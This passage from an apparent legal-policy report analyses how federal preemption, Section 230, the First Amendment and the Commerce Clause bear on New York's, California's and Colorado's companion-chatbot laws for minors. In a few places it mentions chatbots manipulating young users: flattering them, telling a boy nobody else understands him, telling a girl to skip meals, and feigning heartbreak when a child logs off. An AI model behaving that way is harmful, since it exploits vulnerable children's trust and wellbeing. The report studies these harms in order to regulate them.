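EPIC, Common Sense Media and many state attorneys general want states to remain free to act. Their best evidence is that Congress has been slow, which has left most of the country without a rule. New York enacted Article 47 seven months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and more than a year and a half later Congress has still passed no chatbot law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but has not become law.

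New York could copy the exception in California's memory rule for information that keeps a child safe. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum suggested to the Associated Press that the two states' different approaches could become models for others when legislatures return in 2027.

Legislators learn little from states passing different laws unless someone measures the results. The federal CHATBOT Act would commission a study of how chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health, and a separate review of whether its parental controls work. States could pay for similar research, but a national study could compare many states at once.

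The Associated Press reported that governors accept that Washington has more power than they do to deal with the threats from AI. A federal minimum standard would use that power while leaving state laws in place. It could require a basic notice and crisis protocol in the 38 states without a companion chatbot law, and standardize the reports that operators file.

A federal limit on what states can require makes less sense while the evidence on memory, flattery and time limits is so limited. If Congress had made New York's Article 47 the maximum in 2025, no state could have added rules for minors, and New York could not have passed Article 48.

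## Can federal law or the courts override the state laws?

Congress could override every state law on chatbots, but it has not done so, and the president cannot do it alone. The more immediate risk to these laws is a lawsuit, most likely a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. As of December 5, 2026, no company, trade group or federal agency appears to have challenged New York's, California's or Colorado's chatbot laws in court. Rulings on similar laws suggest that the states could easily defend requiring a notice that a chatbot isn't human, but that New York would have trouble defending its ban on a chatbot's personal opinions.

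### How federal law displaces state law

Valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. Lawyers call this preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes its main forms:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. If it provided that no state may regulate companion chatbots, New York could no longer enforce Article 47.
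- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The proposed CHATBOT Act's duty to delete some children's data could conflict with Adam's Law in this way.
- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. If a federal agency licensed every companion chatbot and approved its safety features, a court might infer that states could add nothing.

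Obstruction is the hardest of these to predict. The CHATBOT Act would also let parents control a chatbot's memory, but New York's Article 48 bans personal memory even if a parent wants it. Although a company could comply with both by leaving memory off, it could argue that New York was obstructing Congress's plan to leave the choice to parents.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A federal safety rule had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court barred a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags, even though the federal statute expressly preserved some state claims.

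A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* describes a presumption in the states' favor that Congress does not displace their traditional powers unless it clearly means to. Those powers include protecting children's health and safety.

### Why an executive order is not enough

Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can make law that overrides a state statute. The Institute for Law & AI points out that President Trump's December 2025 order isn't written to override state laws by itself.

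The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's rules.

The order could still lead to preemption, because it directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be valid only if Congress had given the commission authority over AI models, and no statute clearly gives it that authority.

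The Justice Department's lawsuits against states may rely on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, preemption or other theories, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) predicts that these theories will face significant obstacles in court. A preemption suit over a chatbot law would be especially difficult to win because Congress has passed no chatbot statute that the state law could conflict with.

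### How the wording of a federal clause decides the result

The table applies three possible federal clauses to four state laws. The first, a total ban, would stop states from enforcing any law that regulates AI systems. The second would do the same but exempt laws that protect children's safety. The third, a federal minimum, would let states give users more protection than Congress does.

| State law | Total ban | Ban that spares child safety | Federal minimum |
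|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Displaced | Probably displaced, at least for adults | Survives |
| New York, Article 48 | Displaced | Probably survives | Mostly survives |
| California, Adam's Law | Displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Displaced | Rules for minors survive; rules for adults probably don't | Survives |

New York might try to keep enforcing Article 47 for minors under the exemption for child safety. But Article 47 doesn't require operators to find out users' ages, so the state would have trouble showing which users the law still protected.

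A company could also object that Article 48 makes adults prove their age. New York would reply that the checks exist only to protect minors, and the state's argument seems better.

Even a federal minimum could still lead to disputes, because a stricter rule is not always more protective. A company could argue that Article 48's memory rule, which may block an allergy warning, protects a child less than a federal law that allowed the warning.

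Small differences in a federal bill's wording could determine which state laws it overrides. The June 2026 House draft would probably have spared most chatbot rules because it covered only state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

A federal ban on state AI laws might also leave older laws in force. The eight states' suits against OpenAI, which Zweifel-Keegan discusses in *A view from DC*, rely on consumer protection laws that apply to every business, so the ban might not stop them.

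If Congress barred state chatbot laws, the wording of the ban would determine whether families could still sue for negligence. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block an ordinary injury suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did block such a suit. Congress can avoid this uncertainty with a savings clause, which lists what a federal law leaves in place. Duke University (2022) describes one kind, under which complying with the federal statute does not excuse a company from liability under state law.

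### The children's privacy act

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits how online services collect personal information from children under 13. It bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities" under the act. An operator could argue that Adam's Law is inconsistent because it restricts data more tightly than COPPA does.

The argument that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) overrides stricter state limits on selling children's data is weak. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed families to bring state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids. COPPA overrides "inconsistent" state rules, which the court read to mean rules that contradict the act or obstruct its purposes, and a stricter limit on selling a child's data does neither.

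COPPA is even less likely to override most other chatbot duties. It regulates personal information rather than statements such as a chatbot's claim to love someone, and it doesn't cover data about teenagers.

COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, could conflict with Adam's Law in one narrow case. COPPA lets parents forbid a company to keep a young child's information "in retrievable form". If the parent of a 12-year-old demanded that a company delete a crisis record that Adam's Law requires it to keep, the company might be unable to obey both laws. COPPA would then probably prevail, but only for that record.

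The industry has also cited COPPA as a policy model. In *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), a letter opposing the bill that became Article 48, the technology trade association CCIA asked New York to protect only those under 13, as COPPA does. CCIA argued that a 16-year-old doing research needs a wider range of material than a seven-year-old does. It didn't claim that federal law required this age limit.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's own words?

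Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 says that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. It also overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it. If a user posts a lie on a social network, the person it harms can usually sue the user but not the network.

Section 230's protection does not cover content that a company is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing. A language model composes a new reply to each message, and the company trained the model and wrote its instructions. Courts should therefore usually treat the company as at least partly responsible for the reply.

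A company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, because it learned from their text and responds to the user's prompt. This argument is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but much less so when it tells a boy that nobody else understands him, since no website or user wrote that sentence to him.

Character.AI is a harder case because its users create many of the characters. If one user wrote a character's opening line and the app showed it unchanged to another, Section 230 might protect the company from liability for that line, but the model would still generate the rest of the character's side of the conversation.

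No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that it does not, but his remark was not a ruling. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's case.

The two defenses also undermine each other, because a company that claims a reply is its own protected speech can't easily claim that someone else provided it. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside Section 230.

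Many of the state duties don't treat a company as a publisher. An operator can show an AI notice, check a user's age and report its crisis referrals regardless of who is legally responsible for the chatbot's replies.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

A First Amendment challenge to limits on what chatbots say must start with whether their output is speech or a product, because the state needs much less justification to regulate a product than to regulate speech.

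In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech. She left the question open and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but news reports often described the decision as a ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbots. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the arguments when it considered the bill that became Adam's Law, starting with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a social media company's choices about which posts to show, even when an algorithm carries them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken as a system makes more of the choices itself.

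A language model often produces text that nobody at the company foresaw. The committee quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who says that AI, like a toaster, has no free speech rights of its own. But he adds that restricting AI's speech might violate the rights of people.

Those human beings could be the chatbot's designers. A company that carefully shapes how its chatbot discusses religion has a fairly good claim that the answers express its own views. The claim is weak if the chatbot unexpectedly tells a girl to skip meals, because nobody at the company meant to communicate that.

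The argument from listeners' rights is probably stronger. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without considering whether the foreign senders had any rights. An adult who wants a chatbot's opinion on a novel could make a similar claim. The committee doubted that courts would extend this right to children receiving text that a machine produces to keep them engaged.

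Courts have protected people who use AI to express themselves. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. That protection may not extend to a companion chatbot's replies, because users usually don't choose what the chatbot says the way someone making a parody with AI chooses its message.

A cautious legislature should assume that courts will give chatbot output at least some protection, and consider how well each duty would survive a legal challenge on that basis.

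### Notices

Governments can more easily require businesses to disclose facts than restrict what businesses say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome.

California had required some clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about state-funded abortions. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned a controversial subject and services the clinics didn't provide. The Court also found that California had no adequate reason for making unlicensed clinics post a long notice in as many as 13 languages.

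A notice that a chatbot isn't human states a fact about the company's own product that nobody seriously disputes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the notices in an early version of Adam's Law were factual and placed little burden on companies.

Other notices are easier to challenge in court. A reminder to take a break gives advice rather than a fact, and SB 243's warning that companions may not suit some minors involves a judgment. Colorado's draft rule on type size could be too burdensome even though the notice itself is true. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco's health warning on soda advertisements because it had to fill a fifth of each ad.

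Lawsuits over social media warnings could clarify how far states can go in requiring disclosures. NetChoice sued New York on November 13, 2026 over a law that requires social media companies to show mental health warnings. Foster (2026) objects in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the state writes the message, whereas Article 47 lets operators choose their own words. NetChoice relies on an injunction against a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

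Whether social media is linked to mental illness is also much more disputed than whether a chatbot is human, so New York could lose the warning case and still keep its chatbot notices.

### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to this material and that adults have no right to get it without proving their age.

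That reasoning supports an age check before sexual role-play, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's opinion of a cover letter. A 16-year-old has a right to read most opinions. If New York can't keep those opinions from minors, it has a weak reason to make adults prove their age before reading them.

Courts have started to accept age rules for services other than pornography. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis criticize the ruling as a product of moral panic and treat it as part of the spread of age verification that they expected after the Texas case. The trend they fear would be New York's best hope in court, but the appeals court's rulings don't bind courts in New York.

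NetChoice has also sued New York over Article 45, the state's law on addictive feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Article 48 borrows its age-check methods from that law, but a win for NetChoice wouldn't necessarily stop age checks for chatbots, because Article 48 has its own interim rules.

California's device signal would be easier to defend in court than New York's checks, because most adults would have to enter an age only once and operators have an alternative to determining ages.

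### Limits on content and design

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message usually faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law that limits how a product works, regardless of the content it produces, is more likely to survive a court challenge.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the most important warning for the states, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's research showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. The experiments on flattery and guilt-laden farewells are better evidence of causation because they tested for it, though the farewell experiments involved only adults.

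Article 48's bans on opinions, flattery and emotional appeals depend on what the chatbot says. Its memory rule also depends on content, because it covers health and personal matters but not subjects such as algebra. New York could argue that it is regulating manipulative product features rather than ideas. That argument is convincing for a ban on chatbots pretending to be heartbroken when a child logs off, but much less so for a ban on chatbots saying they prefer one novel to another.

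The time limits and memory settings in Adam's Law are easier to defend, because they apply to conversations on any subject and because parents can change them. Rulings on comparable social media rules are mixed. In 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts addictive feeds for minors, but blocked its rule on displaying like counts. A trial judge had already blocked the law's limits on notifications, so the default ban on notifications in Adam's Law may also be vulnerable.

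The risk assessments in Adam's Law face a different problem. In 2024, the same appeals court blocked part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code because it required companies to give an opinion on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. California could answer that Adam's Law requires companies to assess the dangers of their own products, as car seat makers do in safety tests. This argument is good for physical danger, but emotional harm from conversations seems closer to the harmful content at issue in the 2024 case.

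Advertising gets less First Amendment protection than other speech. The Senate committee thought the limits on targeting children with ads were narrow enough, because an ad inside a chat can feel like a friend's recommendation.

In 2014, Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide but held that its ban on encouraging or advising suicide violated the First Amendment. Article 48 covers output that promotes suicide as well as output that facilitates it. The provision on promoting suicide is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, though a court would probably be more willing to uphold it than Minnesota's ban because it protects minors.

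### Vagueness

Courts can also strike down a law if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it prohibits. They usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, but they demand greater clarity when a law restricts speech.

CCIA complained that businesses could not tell in advance whether an output counted as flattery or used "matters personal to the user". It also said that the ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could prohibit basic public health advice. That is plausible, since a chatbot might tell a contagious teenager to stay home, but a court could easily read the ban as covering only emotional isolation.

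The enacted text, as the New York State Senate printed it, has other unclear phrases. It bans features that are deceptive to minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", and defines deception to include creating "an atmosphere conducive to fraud". A game designer would struggle to apply these phrases to a talking fantasy character.

The attorney general could define these terms by regulation, and a court might wait for her to do so. California's drafters seem to have learned from the Design Code, parts of which courts have also blocked for vagueness. The Senate committee contrasted that law's subjective standards, which are based on potential detriment to a child, with the bill's clear prohibitions on advertising.

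### Which duties are most exposed?

The table below ranks the duties by how likely a court is to block them, starting with the least likely. The ranking assumes that courts will treat chatbot output as speech. If they don't, they would be much less likely to block the duties in the last row.

| Rank | Duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Short, factual and about the company's own product |
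| 2 | Crisis referral | Factual, with a very strong interest in saving lives |
| 3 | Limits on sexual content for minors | Long-standing precedent, though a broad rule could cover some sex education |
| 4 | Default limits on time, notifications and memory in California | Mostly independent of content, and parents can change them; mixed rulings |
| 5 | Risk assessments | May force a company to give an opinion about emotional harm |
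| 6 | Age checks before ordinary conversation features | Burden adults' access to lawful speech |
| 7 | New York's bans on opinions, flattery and use of personal matters | Based on content, partly vague, and parents can't consent |

A court that strikes down one duty may leave the rest of the law in force. Article 48 has a severability clause that requires this, so a judge could block the ban on opinions and keep the ban on sexual content.

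Under *Moody*, a company that challenges an entire law must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That is difficult to show when the law contains a dozen separate restrictions. A suit by one company over one feature would have a better chance.

### Can a state regulate a national product?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden that commerce. A company could argue that New York's law in effect regulates chatbots nationwide, because operators can't easily build a separate version for each state.

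*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the states' best precedent. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

The chatbot laws are even easier to defend in one respect. Pork producers had to change farms in Iowa to sell in California, but a chatbot company can comply with New York's law by changing only what users there see. A company that also gives Texans the restricted version does so by choice.

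On the other side, a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent online material in 1997, partly because website owners couldn't keep New Yorkers out. Companies can locate users much more accurately now, though not perfectly near a state border.

The companies could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit. Several justices in *Ross* doubted that judges can compare such different things, and a court would be unlikely to put a national company's convenience above protecting children from suicide. Article 48's bans on mild flattery have a smaller benefit, so they would again be the easiest to challenge.

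### What courts have done so far

The nearest challenges involve other AI laws and social media. This table gives their status on December 5, 2026.

| Challenge | State law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Enforcement paused by agreement; law repealed; no ruling on its validity |
| xAI against Minnesota | Ban on AI tools that "nudify" images | Injunction denied; appeal filed |
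| NetChoice against New York | Social media warnings | Filed in November 2026 |
| NetChoice against New York | Article 45 on addictive feeds | Filed in November 2026 |
| Suit against California | Social media warnings (AB 56) | Filed in October 2026 |
| NetChoice against Minnesota | Social media warnings | State has asked the court to dismiss |

Federal officials can most plausibly claim victory in the Colorado case. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

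Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's coming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado repealed the act before the court made that ruling. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, overstates these events by saying that the federal task force "won its first legal challenge" and that the court fully blocked enforcement.

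The equal protection claim wouldn't work well against chatbot laws, which distinguish between users by age. Courts allow states to do that for almost any rational reason.

Minnesota's case is a better guide to how a challenge to Article 48 might begin. The state banned technology that adds realistic nudity to images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, claiming that the law restricted speech based on its content. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported the company. Federal lawyers may therefore oppose a state law even when it is meant to protect people.

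On September 4, the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the law's enactment and found no irreparable harm. He didn't discuss whether the company was likely to win its free speech claim. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state.

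A company that wants to block Article 48 before it takes effect on January 1, 2027 has little time left. The governor signed the law 38 days before December 5, and a judge in New York could treat a late request to block it as a sign that the harm isn't urgent. The company could still sue after the law takes effect, but it would have to comply or risk penalties while it waited for a ruling.
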